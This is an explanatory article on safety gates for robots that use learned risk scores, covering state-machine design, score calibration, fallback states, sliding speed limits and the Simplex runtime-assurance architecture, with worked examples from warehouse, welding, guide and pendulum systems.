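# State machines driven by machine-learning risk assessments in robots: what they add to safety and how they fail

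## How a risk score comes to change what a robot does

A state machine is a controller that is always in exactly one of a fixed list of states and moves between them by stated rules. In a robot, each state (or mode) sets what the machine may do, such as drive at full speed, creep or stand still. A move from one state to another is called a transition, and the condition that must hold for it to happen is called its guard. Programmers have used state machines to define robot behaviour for decades, and *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022), a study of open-source robot software, still treats them as the standard for comparing newer methods.

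A guard can test a simple condition, such as whether a bumper is pressed or a timer has expired, or it can test the output of a learned model. The model takes in the current camera image and outputs a risk score, a number that estimates how dangerous the situation is, and the guard compares that score with a threshold. The risk score, the guard and the transition together form a gate, which determines which behaviour may control the motors.

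Companies usually assess a robot's risks once, before it starts work. Grimmeisen, Sautter and Morozov (2024), in *Concept*, argue that the assessment must continue while the robot runs if a learned controller picks its movements, because engineers cannot tell from inspecting such a controller what it will do. They propose a design for simulated robots, aimed mainly at hardware failures, so their paper gives a reason to assess risk during operation but does not show that anyone can do it well.

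### From a camera frame to a motor command

In this example, a warehouse robot with wheels and an arm drives among people at up to 1 m/s. A model uses camera images to score the risk from nearby people ten times a second, from 0 (no danger) to 1. The robot has four states. In NORMAL, it may drive at full speed. In SLOW, it may drive at no more than 0.3 m/s. In STOP, the wheels and arm stand still, and the robot resumes by itself once the danger has passed. In WAIT FOR RESET, it also stands still, but only a person can restart it. These numbers and the thresholds in the table are made up for illustration.

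| From | To | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| NORMAL | SLOW | score above 0.3 and up to 0.7 |
| NORMAL or SLOW | STOP | score above 0.7 |
| SLOW | NORMAL | score 0.3 or less |
| STOP | SLOW | score 0.7 or less |
| STOP | WAIT FOR RESET | score still above 0.7 after 30 seconds |
| NORMAL, SLOW or STOP | WAIT FOR RESET | no new score for half a second (overrides the other rows) |
| WAIT FOR RESET | SLOW | a person presses the reset button |

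Suppose the robot is driving at full speed and a worker steps out from between two racks. The camera model is a classifier that its developers trained on images people had labelled safe or risky, adjusting it until its output matched the labels. It gives a risk score of 0.46 to a frame in which the worker is half hidden. This score satisfies the guard for the transition from NORMAL to SLOW, so the state changes. The navigation software still requests 1 m/s because its route hasn't changed, but the gate lets only 0.3 m/s through to the wheels. A tenth of a second later the worker is in full view, the score is 0.81, and the permitted speed drops to zero. A robot at full speed travels 10 cm between two scores, plus the distance it needs to brake.

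SLOW and STOP are fallbacks, simpler behaviours that the robot switches to when the gate fires. Real robots have similar fallbacks. For example, the supervisor of the guide robot in *BUDD-e* (2025) has a low-speed state and stopped states, one of which ends only when the user acknowledges it by hand.

A gate can also work without named states. In *TRACE* (2026), a system for robots that follow a moving target, a small neural network gives a collision-risk score between 0 and 1. When the score passes 0.868, the gate scales down the planned motion by fixed factors, the strongest of which is 0.25. The gate can only weaken motions the planner proposes, not add its own. This amounts to a state machine with two states, full motion and reduced motion.

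### What the number means

Engineers usually define risk by both the likelihood and the severity of harm. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, also defines it this way, and defines a hazard as a condition that may cause harm. Unless the people who labelled the training data considered severity, a score learned from the labels "safe" and "risky" carries little information about it, and a brushed sleeve and a crushed foot could both score 0.8.

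Nor is the score automatically a likelihood. A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, or in symbols

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{score} = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s.$$

If the warehouse model is calibrated, a hundred of every thousand frames it scores at 0.1 should contain a real hazard. If only twenty do, the model overstates the danger fivefold at that score. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply the same definition to a robot's confidence in its own success, so a robot should complete 80% of the trials to which it assigns 80% confidence. They tested four vision-language-action policies (large learned models that turn camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot movements) in simulation and found them miscalibrated, overconfident in some components of the movement and underconfident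 in others.

A risk score can rank situations correctly even if it is badly calibrated. For example, squaring every score from a perfectly calibrated model keeps the order the same, and a gate still fires at exactly the same moments if its threshold is squared too. But a score of 0.1 becomes 0.01, which no longer matches the observed frequency. The score in *TRACE* ranks risk well but is not a calibrated probability, so its developers chose the threshold by measuring how often the gate fired and how many collisions it prevented. This method is workable as long as the robot stays in conditions like those in which they measured both.

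Any threshold allows two kinds of error. A false stop is a switch to the fallback when there was no hazard, as when a flapping plastic sheet scores 0.75 and the warehouse robot halts for it. A missed hazard is a real hazard for which the gate fires too late or not at all, as when a worker kneeling behind a pallet scores 0.2 and the robot drives on at full speed. In *TRACE*, a dangerous step with too low a score goes to the motors unchanged because the gate has no other information. False stops are hard to count because, when the robot halts and no collision follows, the stop may have been needless or may have prevented the collision. Gao and colleagues therefore want separate evidence of whether a hazard was present before anyone counts an alarm as false.

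Both errors become more likely when the input is out of distribution, that is, unlike the data developers used to train the model or set its threshold. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. They also point out that there is no agreed, precise definition of when data count as out of distribution. Classifiers are often confidently wrong on such inputs, so a strange scene can produce a score of 0.02 instead of a middling score that would at least trip the lower threshold.

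### Two things to assess

The monitor is the component that observes the robot or its surroundings and produces the signal for the gate. The warehouse robot's camera model monitors the surroundings by checking whether a person is near. It does not detect whether the arm is holding the box it just reached for.

The second matter is whether the robot's own policy, the learned model that chooses its movements, is about to fail. Many policies assign a probability to each action they choose, but these probabilities are an unreliable guide to whether the policy is about to fail. *CalVLA* (2026) explains that a policy can keep issuing confident actions after a missed grasp, because training by imitation teaches it which action a demonstrator took but does not explicitly teach it whether the whole attempt will succeed.

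So a monitor of the policy usually draws on other evidence as well. Gao and colleagues sort this evidence into three kinds: the health of the system (such as old images or an overheating processor), the consistency and progress of the behaviour, and predictions of how the attempt will end. Each kind catches different failures. For example, a robot may pass every health check while picking up the wrong cup. Most monitors made for vision-language-action policies assess the policy itself.

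The risk to nearby people and the risk that the policy fails can each be high while the other is low. If a person walks up to an arm that is working perfectly, the robot should slow down even though its policy is not failing. If the arm is about to drop a box in an empty aisle, the score for nearby people stays close to zero. A designer can merge both scores into one number that triggers the guard in either case, but that number doesn't identify which risk is high. The sensible reaction may depend on which it is, since backing away from a person makes sense but doesn't fix a bad grip.

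### An early case: ILeSiA

In *ILeSiA*, Vanc, Franzese and colleagues (2024) built about the simplest complete gate of this kind, on a single robot arm with a camera near its gripper. A person first guides the arm by hand through a task, such as picking up a peg, and the arm then repeats the recorded path. The risk is that something has changed since the recording, such as a missing peg, an open door that should be closed, or a hand in the way.

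The score comes about in two steps. A neural network compresses each greyscale image, 64 by 64 pixels, into 12 numbers, to which the system adds the time elapsed within the task, since an open door may be a fault at the start and the goal at the end. A Gaussian process then turns these numbers into a score. This is a statistical method that predicts a value from similar training examples, here 0 for safe and 1 for risky, and also gives a standard deviation, which grows as the input gets less like those examples. With the prediction $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, the risk score is

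$$r = \min(1, \max(0, \mu + \sigma)).$$

Adding $\sigma$ is important because, far from all training examples, this particular model's prediction falls back towards 0, which on its own would mean "safe". There, $\sigma$ grows and pushes the score up, so an unfamiliar image counts as risky until someone has looked at it. Because $r$ combines an estimate of danger with a measure of unfamiliarity, it is not a probability of failure.

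If $r$ exceeds 0.5, the midpoint between the two labels, the arm pauses and asks its supervisor to confirm or reject the alarm. The answer becomes a new training example. The state machine has two states, running and paused, and leaves the paused state only when a person answers. The same score covers both objects of assessment, since it rises both when a hand is in the picture and when the arm is about to miss a peg.

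The team tested three tasks and compared the Gaussian process with an ordinary neural network that had no $\sigma$ to add. On kinds of fault that had appeared in training, the two had similar accuracy, with the Gaussian process at 91.8% to 99.3%, depending on the task, and the neural network at 90.5% to 93.9%. The gap was much wider on new kinds of fault, namely hands and clutter, where the Gaussian process detected 73.9% to 92.3% and the neural network 28.2% to 52.1%. Overall, the Gaussian process detected 85 of 100 new faults and the neural network detected 38.

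Vanc and colleagues present the method as a way to protect people as well as tasks, but 15 misses in 100 is far too many when people are at risk. The percentages also come from small samples (the 73.9% is 17 cases out of 23), and all of them come from one arm on fixed paths in a laboratory, where lighting and camera shake were no concern. In the test runs shown, the arm carried on after an alarm, so the experiment measured how well the score detects faults, but not how many failures pausing would have prevented. Some false alarms occurred because the first network compressed an image so badly that the peg disappeared from it. ILeSiA is an early step, but it is useful for seeing what a gate can gain from a score that rises with unfamiliarity.

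### Why the decision sits outside the learned model

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that every command should pass through a separate safety layer, which engineers can check and update without retraining the rest of the system. The alternative is to train one large model both to do the job and to be careful about it. They object that catastrophic failures are rare in training data, so a model learns least about the cases that matter most, and if its own caution fails, nothing else can stop its command from reaching the motors. This is a position paper without experiments, but the idea has a long history in control engineering. In the Simplex architecture, for instance, a verified backup controller takes over from a more capable one that nobody can verify.

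A state machine suits this role because it is small enough to check completely. The warehouse robot has four states, three score ranges, and three yes-or-no conditions (a recent score, 30 seconds elapsed, the button pressed), which makes 96 combinations. An engineer who checks them all will find a mistake in the table above. If someone presses the reset button while the score is 0.9, the robot moves to SLOW and may creep forward until the next score stops it. Adding "and a new score of 0.7 or less" to the last guard fixes this, as rechecking the combinations confirms. The camera model cannot be checked this way because it has too many possible inputs. Even for ILeSiA's small images, with 256 shades of grey per pixel, the number of possible inputs is nearly ten thousand digits long.

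The gate still contains a learned part, however. Kim and colleagues concede that a safety layer that relies on large learned models may share training data, and therefore blind spots, with the model it is supposed to check. They also object to reducing an assessment to a single number, because this leaves out where the danger is and in which direction it extends. The guard in the warehouse, for example, receives only the score 0.81. An engineer can prove that the repaired table never lets the robot drive on after a new score above 0.7. But this doesn't prove that the score will be above 0.7 when a person is in danger, or that it will rise early enough for braking to help. Establishing that requires evidence about the camera model, the robot and the warehouse.

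## Choosing the states and what the robot does in each

The states in the warehouse robot example were already defined, but the designer of a real robot has to derive them, preferably from the hazards rather than the robot's available speeds. The designer lists the hazards, groups them by the response they need, assigns a state to each response, and then writes every transition into and out of each state. The transitions out need as much thought as the transitions in, because a robot that leaves a safe state too early starts moving again in front of the same hazard.

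### A life cycle for each hazard

*Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) models each hazard as a small state machine with three phases: inactive, active and mitigated. An endangerment event, such as a person stepping into the robot's path, makes the hazard active. A mitigation event, such as the robot halting, moves the hazard to the mitigated phase, in which the robot has responded but has not returned to normal work. A resumption event makes the hazard inactive again. A mitigated hazard can also become active again, for example if a fault sets the halted robot moving.

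The phases help a designer decide which hazards need a state of their own. If a self-driving car follows another too closely, braking opens the gap and the hazard goes straight from active to inactive, so the car doesn't need a waiting state in between. But if its battery leaks, the car has to reach a repair shop and stay there until someone has fixed the leak, so it does need one. Gleirscher also allows hazards with no mitigation, such as the injury itself, and these mark where the model ends.

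One hazard can also disable the response to another. Failed brakes, for example, leave a vehicle unable to brake when it is following too closely. The designer can find such cases by going through the combinations of phases. Four hazards with three phases each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, though many will be impossible or irrelevant for a given robot. If nobody listed a hazard, the model has no phase or event for it, and therefore no state that deals with it. Gleirscher says explicitly that the model covers only identified risks and cannot support claims of "absolute safety".

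### Four hazards in a welding cell

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) applies the method to a cell at a British manufacturer, where an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder work around a shared bench. In the existing cell, two sensors trigger an emergency stop if a person approaches the welder or reaches into the bench while the machines are active. The paper replaces this single response with four responses, each of which has its own condition for resuming work.

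| Hazard | Response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and robot use the bench at the same time | Robot stands still with its motors powered | Operator has left the bench |
| Operator reaches into the bench while the robot is away | Robot limits its force if it brings a workpiece | Operator has left the bench |
| Operator is inside the safeguarded area while robot or welder is active | Welder off; robot adapts its speed to the operator's distance | Operator has left and acknowledged a notification |
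| Operator is close to the welding spot while robot and welder work | Welder off; robot stands still with its motors powered | Operator has left, and a reset procedure is complete |

The robot does the same thing in the first row as in the last, but it resumes under different conditions. A designer who merged the two into one STOP state would have to choose a single condition for leaving it. Either the welder could restart without a reset after someone had stood next to it, or the operator would have to go through a reset after every reach across the bench. Hazards should therefore share a state only if they need the same response and the same exit condition. The warehouse robot has both STOP and WAIT FOR RESET for this reason, although it stands still in each.

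Several hazards can be active at once, and their responses may conflict. Gleirscher and Calinescu handle this by ordering the modes by how much they allow the robot to do. A mitigation may only switch to a mode at least as restrictive as the present one, and a resumption may only go the other way. Suppose the arm has stopped because the operator is close to the welding spot. The operator is also inside the safeguarded area, which on its own calls only for reduced speed, but this milder response cannot restart the arm. The rule is simple enough to apply on paper, without their software.

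The software becomes useful when each hazard has several possible responses. The engineer scores each response for disruption to production, nuisance to the operator and effort for the machines. In the example, an emergency stop scores 10, 2 and 1. A program then searches for the controller that best balances these scores. The search is manageable partly because, in the largest version of the model, the hazard phases reduce 12,079 hazardous situations in the cell to 122 combinations of phases.

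The model also includes hazards that the sensors miss. Gleirscher and Calinescu assume that the range finder misses 5% of approaches to the welder and that 20% of missed approaches end in an accident, so 1% of all approaches (0.05 × 0.2) end in an accident after the sensor misses them. Better states cannot lower this figure, because a person the sensor misses doesn't trigger a transition. Since the percentages are assumed and the evaluation used a computer model of the cell, the study shows that the method can produce a consistent controller, but not that the cell became safer.

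### Guards made of safety functions

*Towards safety4.0* (Bdiwi, Al Naser and colleagues, 2022) starts from the person's role in the work and distinguishes four levels of interaction. At level 1, people enter the robot's area only in emergencies. At level 2, they share a task with the robot but keep their distance. At level 3, the robot reacts to their movements. At level 4, they touch the robot, for instance to guide a heavy part into place by hand.

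The level determines what kind of stop the robot needs. At level 1, a person in the danger zone is a sign that something has gone wrong, so the robot halts, cuts the torque to its motors, applies its brakes, and waits for someone to press a restart button. At level 2, a person there is doing their job, so the robot halts with its motors powered and restarts by itself when the person leaves. The sensor reading is the same in both cases, so the designer has to decide in advance which one applies.

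Their state machine has ten states: two kinds of stop, an automatic mode and seven ways of working with people. Each guard combines safety functions with AND and OR. A safety function is a monitored capability of the robot's drives or sensors, such as "safe torque off", which disables the motors. For example, the robot leaves the level-1 stop if the danger zone is empty AND someone has pressed the restart button. It leaves the mode in which it moves near people, and stops, if a person enters the danger zone OR a function that supervises its movement is no longer active, for instance because the arm has exceeded its speed limit.

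Gleirscher's method requires the designer to define when a hazard is over, and the Fraunhofer method adds the exact signals that must be true at that moment. But the Fraunhofer guard on the transition into the level-1 stop requires both a person in the danger zone and active functions for stopping, braking and cutting torque. Read literally, this guard would let a brake fault block the transition just when someone is in danger. It would be safer to let the person's presence alone trigger the stop and to check the brake afterwards.

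None of the ten states depends on a learned risk score, but a designer can add one in the same notation. The robot should enter the stop if either the zone sensor or the score indicates danger, and leave it only if the zone is empty and the score is low. A wrongly low score then cannot overrule the zone sensor, though a wrongly high one delays work. Bdiwi and colleagues illustrate their approach with a heavy robot that loads car engines into a milling machine and then presents them to a worker for inspection. They describe how the robot would change modes over one work cycle but report no measurements, so it is unknown whether the scheme reduces accidents or downtime.

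### A guide robot with two kinds of stop

*BUDD-e*, the guide robot for visually impaired people, rolls ahead of the user, who holds a handle on a tether. Its supervisor has five states. The robot travels normally in CRUISE and uses LOW SPEED for the first moments of a trip. It stands still in STOPPED HUMAN, in STOPPED ROBOT, and in LOST, which it enters when it no longer knows its position well enough.

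The robot enters STOPPED HUMAN if it loses track of the user, if the user falls too far behind, if someone requests a stop or if the trip is over. It leaves this state only after a manual acknowledgement. It enters STOPPED ROBOT when something blocks its way, and sets off again automatically as soon as it finds a clear path. Requiring acknowledgement only in the first case makes sense because the robot's sensors can detect that an obstacle has gone, but not that the user has found the handle again and is ready to walk. In the final demonstration, with five volunteers at a Milan hospital in 2023, staff acknowledged the start with a joystick, so the demonstration did not test whether blind users can manage the acknowledgement themselves. The team plans to put a button on the handle.

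The team added LOW SPEED after users had walked into the robot at the start of a trip. In CRUISE, the robot takes the lower of two speeds, one from the path planner, which avoids obstacles, and the other from a distance controller, which tries to keep a fixed gap to the user by matching the user's pace. But the equations the team fitted to the robot's motion imply an average lag of about 2.7 seconds when it speeds up and 1.0 second when it slows down. A user who started walking briskly could therefore reach the robot before it had moved.

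In LOW SPEED, the robot ignores the distance controller and follows the planner's speed directly, so it pulls away faster. It may briefly travel at its maximum speed, which the team considers safe because the phase lasts only a few instants and follows an acknowledgement. A reviewer who relied on the state's name would wrongly assume that it limits the robot to a low speed.

This robot speeds up when a user is too close behind it. If its designers had given it only normal speed, slow and stop, every available response would have made a collision more likely. They included a state for this hazard because they discovered it when testing with people.

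### A six-tonne robot that drives itself home

*Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila, 2026) describes a supervisor for a 6,000 kg off-road robot. The robot finds its position with cameras, and a learned planner chooses its speed and direction. The supervisor checks the robot every 0.05 seconds and has four modes: Run, Warning, Brake and Safe-return. As in BUDD-e, it switches modes according to hand-written conditions, so the two designs are evidence about states and exits but not about learned risk scores.

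The first condition is based on the robot's location. The supervisor draws a circle around the midpoint between start and goal, large enough to contain both with some margin. The robot stays in Run while its distance from the centre is below 85% of the radius. At 85% it enters Warning and slows down, and 10 cm before the edge it enters Brake. The second condition is based on whether the position estimate is still reliable. The robot also brakes if its estimated position jumps by more than 10 cm, its heading jumps by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or the position signal is missing for half a second.

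The numbers show how much one state can depend on another. The planner may request up to 0.25 m/s, and Brake slows the robot by 0.10 m/s every second. The stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{0.25^2}{2 \times 0.10} \approx 0.31\ \text{m},$$

which is three times the 10 cm that remain when braking begins. A robot heading straight for the edge at full speed would overshoot it by about 21 cm. To stop in time, it must already have slowed to 0.14 m/s, and making sure of that is the job of Warning. If someone removed Warning to save time, Brake would no longer keep the robot inside the circle.

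After braking, the supervisor latches into Safe-return, so the robot drives to a fixed inspection site and does not resume its task by itself. In the experiments, this site was the robot's starting point. Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested this with two artificial faults in the position signal, one on asphalt and one on soft ground, and the robot returned both times. The test area had no obstacles, and the researchers state that the result is not a general guarantee of safety.

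A fallback state in which the robot drives needs stronger evidence of safety than one in which it stands still. In these tests, the way home was about 18 m long, whereas the drives between goals were under 7 m, so the robot made its longest journey just after a fault. It also needed to know its position to find the way, although a faulty position signal had triggered the return. The method can work if the fault is brief, but if the signal stays wrong, a heavy robot with no obstacle detection follows a path based on a false position. A separate state for lasting faults, in which the robot stands still until a person restarts it, would avoid this. The robot reportedly returned to within 1 cm of its starting point, but that figure comes from its own position estimate, which was off by about half a metre in a separate assessment against a satellite-based reference.

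### When stopping does harm

Standing still is a good fallback for a six-tonne vehicle on level ground, but BUDD-e can stand still only while its motors run, because it balances on two wheels and must constantly correct its posture. If a gate cut the power, the 40 kg robot would tip over. The distinction between the two stops in the Fraunhofer design therefore matters for any robot that balances. A humanoid that halts with its motors powered stays on its feet, but one that loses motor torque falls, possibly onto the person whose approach caused the stop.

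Stopping can be dangerous for other robots too. A drone that switches off its rotors falls, and one that hovers eventually runs out of battery, so it needs a landing state. An arm that freezes while holding a pot of boiling water over someone's lap prolongs the danger. If the arm has trapped a hand against a shelf, locking the brakes keeps the hand trapped. Even a sensible-looking manoeuvre after a stop can injure someone, as when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over in San Francisco in 2023 with a pedestrian underneath it.

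For each hazard, the designer should therefore ask what happens if the robot freezes at that moment. In the warehouse, STOP is the wrong response to two hazards. If the grip on a box is failing, the robot should lower the box to the nearest surface. If the arm has trapped a hand, the robot should stop pushing and let the person move the arm away. These responses need two new states, say LOWER LOAD and RELEASE.

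With six states there are 6 × 5 = 30 possible transitions, up from 12 with four states, and the designer has to either write a guard for each or rule it out. Some of these decisions are hard, such as when a worker walks up while the robot is lowering a slipping box. STOP would leave the box hanging from a bad grip above the worker's feet, while LOWER LOAD would keep the arm moving close to a person. The ordering rule from the welding cell does not help here, because it works only when the more restrictive mode is also the safer one. The designer has to decide based on the physical details, and might let the robot keep lowering the box very slowly and with little force.

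An active fallback, such as landing, kneeling or putting down a box, also needs more of the robot to be working, including its motors, sensors and controller. So each active fallback needs its own last resort. A humanoid, for example, might crouch to shorten its fall and then cut the power. Standards bodies have only recently taken up this problem. ISO, the international standards organisation, is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, which include legged robots and wheeled ones that balance. The standard was still a working draft in 2025.

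### A switch or a sliding limit

All these designs change the robot's behaviour in jumps. A designer can also use a limit that tightens gradually as the danger grows. Control engineers often do this with a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary of safety. The controller may choose any command that does not make $h$ shrink faster than a permitted rate, which falls to zero as $h$ does.

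The simplest case is a robot that drives straight towards a person who is standing still. Let $d$ be the distance between them and $d_{\min}$ the smallest distance the designer will accept. The safety margin is

$$h = d - d_{\min}.$$

If the robot approaches at speed $v$, the margin shrinks at the rate $v$. The barrier condition says that it may shrink no faster than $g$ times its present size, where $g$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The permitted speed is therefore

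$$v \le g\,h = g\,(d - d_{\min}).$$

With $g$ = 1 per second and $d_{\min}$ = 0.5 m, the robot may drive at 1.0 m/s when the person is 1.5 m away and at 0.5 m/s when the person is 1.0 m away, and it must stop at 0.5 m. If it always drives at the limit, the margin shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. This holds only if the robot can slow down as quickly as the limit falls, which at 1.0 m/s requires a deceleration of 1.0 m/s², and if the person stands still. If the person walks towards the robot at speed $w$, the permitted speed falls to $g\,h - w$, so the robot must stop when a person 1.5 m away walks towards it at 1.0 m/s.

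By contrast, a robot with fixed speed steps might slow from 1.0 m/s to 0.3 m/s when a person is closer than 1.2 m, and stop at 0.5 m. At 1.1 m, it moves at 0.3 m/s, although the sliding limit would allow 0.6 m/s. It also changes speed abruptly, and if the measured distance fluctuates around 1.2 m, it may switch repeatedly between its two speeds. The designer can prevent this by adding hysteresis, so that the robot slows down at 1.2 m but speeds up again only when the person is, say, 1.4 m away. A sliding limit avoids these problems when the robot only needs to do the same thing more slowly.

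Errors in perception still affect the sliding limit. Suppose the robot overestimates distances by 0.5 m. At a true distance of 1.0 m it perceives 1.5 m, so the limit permits 1.0 m/s, twice the intended 0.5 m/s. If the error persists, it cancels the whole 0.5 m safety distance. The perceived margin is then $(d + 0.5) - 0.5 = d$, where $d$ is the true distance in metres, so the permitted speed reaches zero only when the robot touches the person.

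The switching robot also makes mistakes, but at different distances. At a true 1.0 m, it perceives 1.5 m and drives at 1.0 m/s instead of 0.3 m/s, a larger increase than the doubling under the sliding limit. At a true 0.6 m, it perceives 1.1 m and correctly stays at 0.3 m/s, whereas the sliding limit permits 0.6 m/s instead of 0.1 m/s. An error affects the switching robot's speed only if it moves the measured distance across a threshold, while the sliding limit changes in proportion to every error. Designers can correct for this in both designs by adding the largest expected error to the safety distances. With $d_{\min}$ = 1.0 m, the sliding limit again stops the misperceiving robot at a true 0.5 m. However, a robot with perfect perception would then stop a full metre away, and the designer has to know how large the error can get.

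A learned risk score doesn't fit this scheme well. The derivation works because distance has a unit and the designer knows how driving changes it. The designer has no comparable equation for how much a score of 0.46 will rise if the robot drives 10 cm further. A gate can still reduce the speed as the score rises, as *TRACE* does, but the barrier argument doesn't apply. Heydari Shahna and colleagues consider such guarantees difficult to design even with ordinary physical quantities for a large robot, whose motion depends on many variables at once.

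Many designs combine the two methods by putting a sliding limit inside a state. BUDD-e adjusts its speed continuously in CRUISE, and in one of the ten Fraunhofer states the speed depends on the distance to the nearest person. Separate states are still necessary when the robot must switch to a different action, such as lowering a box it was carrying, instead of just slowing down. They are also necessary when a person must give permission before work resumes, because a limit based on measured distance relaxes as soon as the distance grows.

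### Behaviour trees

Programmers can also arrange the modes as a behaviour tree. The program runs through the branches from the top many times a second, and each branch returns a status of success, failure or still running. At some nodes, the program tries the branches in a fixed order until one succeeds or is still running. If the first branch is "if a person is too close, stand still", it takes priority over everything after it on every pass.

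This saves work in a robot with many tasks. In a plain state machine with ten working modes, the designer has to write ten transitions to STOP, and if one is forgotten, no alarm can interrupt that mode. In a tree, one branch covers all ten. Designers of state machines can get the same effect by nesting the ten modes inside one larger state with a single transition to STOP.

Trees are less convenient when the robot has to remember something. When the person steps back, the condition in the first branch no longer holds, and the robot resumes its work on the next pass. To make the robot wait for a reset button, the programmer has to store a flag that records the earlier alarm and ensure that only the button clears it. The flag acts as a state, but a reviewer can easily overlook it because it does not appear in the tree's structure.

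Little evidence shows whether state machines or behavior trees are safer. *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications*, the study of open-source robot software, compares the languages and how programmers use them, not how often the robots hurt people or stop for no reason. For a gate with a handful of states and a manual reset, a table of transitions is easier to check than a tree, but a tree becomes more appealing when one safety condition has to interrupt dozens of different tasks.

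## What the gate can guarantee, and on what conditions

Even with a well-chosen list of states, a robot is safe only if it is in the right state at the right moment. To prove that it will be, engineers usually build on the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and is the model for much of what they now call runtime assurance. Runtime assurance means enforcing safety while a system runs instead of proving beforehand that its controller never makes a mistake.

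### From factory upgrades to learned controllers

Simplex was originally meant to let industrial and defence systems accept new control software without shutting down, and had nothing to do with machine learning (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*). The standard protection against faults was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority, but this doesn't work for upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote the new version, and if they upgrade the majority, the new version wins the vote even when it is faulty.

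Simplex pairs two different controllers instead. The high-performance controller is unverified, while the fallback is simple enough to verify but may perform less well. A monitor switches to the fallback when the high-performance controller is about to cause harm. The two controllers may issue quite different commands as long as both meet the safety requirements. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation under Sha, describes Simplex more broadly as combining any two algorithms so that the result is as safe as one and as capable as the other. A learned controller is an obvious candidate for the more capable algorithm.

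Sha and colleagues sort a plant's states into operational states, in which it works correctly; mishap states, in which something breaks or someone gets hurt; and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. They assume that the controllers can observe the plant's state. This is reasonable for a factory process with a sensor on each valve, but the state of a robot among people includes where those people are, which the robot has to infer from images.

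### Four conditions

The safety argument for a Simplex gate has four parts:

1. The fallback keeps the robot safe from every situation in the recoverable set, the situations from which it can still prevent harm if it takes over now.
2. The monitor fires before the robot leaves this set.
3. The switch takes effect before the robot leaves it.
4. Every command to the motors passes through the gate.

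While the robot is inside the recoverable set, the unverified controller may take any action, because the fallback can still prevent harm. The fallback takes over before the robot leaves the set, and from then on its own safety proof applies. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how good the unverified controller is.

For the warehouse robot and a person standing still, the recoverable set contains every situation in which the person is further away than the robot's stopping distance, $v^2/2a$. With a deceleration $a$ of 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s. It also drives 10 cm between two camera readings, so the monitor must fire on any reading taken at 0.6 m or less, because by the next one the robot may already be too close. Delays in computing the score or applying the brakes add to this distance, and so does the person's movement. Someone who walks towards the robot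 at 1 m/s covers another metre in the second it takes to brake, so the set then begins at 1.5 m. The monitor therefore needs accurate estimates of the person's speed as well as their position.

A learned classifier does not meet the second condition. Engineers can still verify the brakes, measure the delays and inspect the wiring. But the classifier computes how much an image resembles images that people labelled risky, not whether the robot is inside the recoverable set, and no derivation connects a score of 0.7 with a distance of 0.6 m. If a worker kneels behind a pallet and the score stays at 0.2, the gate doesn't trigger the fallback, which would have worked, and the robot drives out of the recoverable set. Engineers can prove that the robot stops in time if the score exceeds 0.7 whenever a person is within the critical distance, but they can only measure how often the score exceeds 0.7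 when a person is that close.

### A pendulum and a rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the architecture on two machines and kept learned components out of the monitor. They ran everything on one computer, using a hypervisor, which is software that divides a computer into isolated virtual computers. The rich domain runs the neural network on Linux, while the safe domain runs the monitor and the fallback and is the only one with access to the motors. This separation protects the third and fourth conditions. Neural network software is built for average speed, so its outputs sometimes arrive late, and the large code base around it gives attackers many ways in, but the separation should keep both problems from reaching the motors.

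The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm and must stay balanced upright. Its state $x$ consists of two angles and two angular velocities. The team calculated a region from which the fallback can bring the rod back upright and described it by a single number,

$$x^{\mathsf T} P x < 1,$$

where $P$ is a fixed 4-by-4 matrix. The number is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. The monitor computes it every 2 milliseconds, switches to the fallback at 1, and switches back only below 0.1. It looks like a risk score with hysteresis, but here the threshold has a physical meaning. Below 1, the fallback can recover the pendulum, provided the equations describe the real one well enough.

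When someone pushed the rod, the small neural network balancing it began to lose control. The fallback took over and steadied the rod, and then the network resumed. In 10,000 measurements, the longest round trip from the safe domain to the network and back took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond control period. The monitor also checks whether a new answer has arrived from the network and can switch to the fallback if it hasn't, so the rod stays balanced when an answer is late, though performance drops somewhat.

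Nesti and colleagues point out a gap in their argument. The monitor tests the present state, but a bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next test. A strict guarantee would require the monitor to predict one step ahead. They left this out to save computing time, because the calculated region is much smaller than the real one and the problem never occurred in their experiments. To check the calculated region, they sampled its edge in simulation while varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%. They found no point from which the fallback failed, but they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

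Other designs switch even later. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) describes a robot that learns while it walks through a forest. Its coordinator hands control to the verified module once the measured state is outside the set that the robot must never leave. Taken literally, this rule acts only after the robot has broken the requirement. It protects the robot only if the designers draw the set well inside the true limits.

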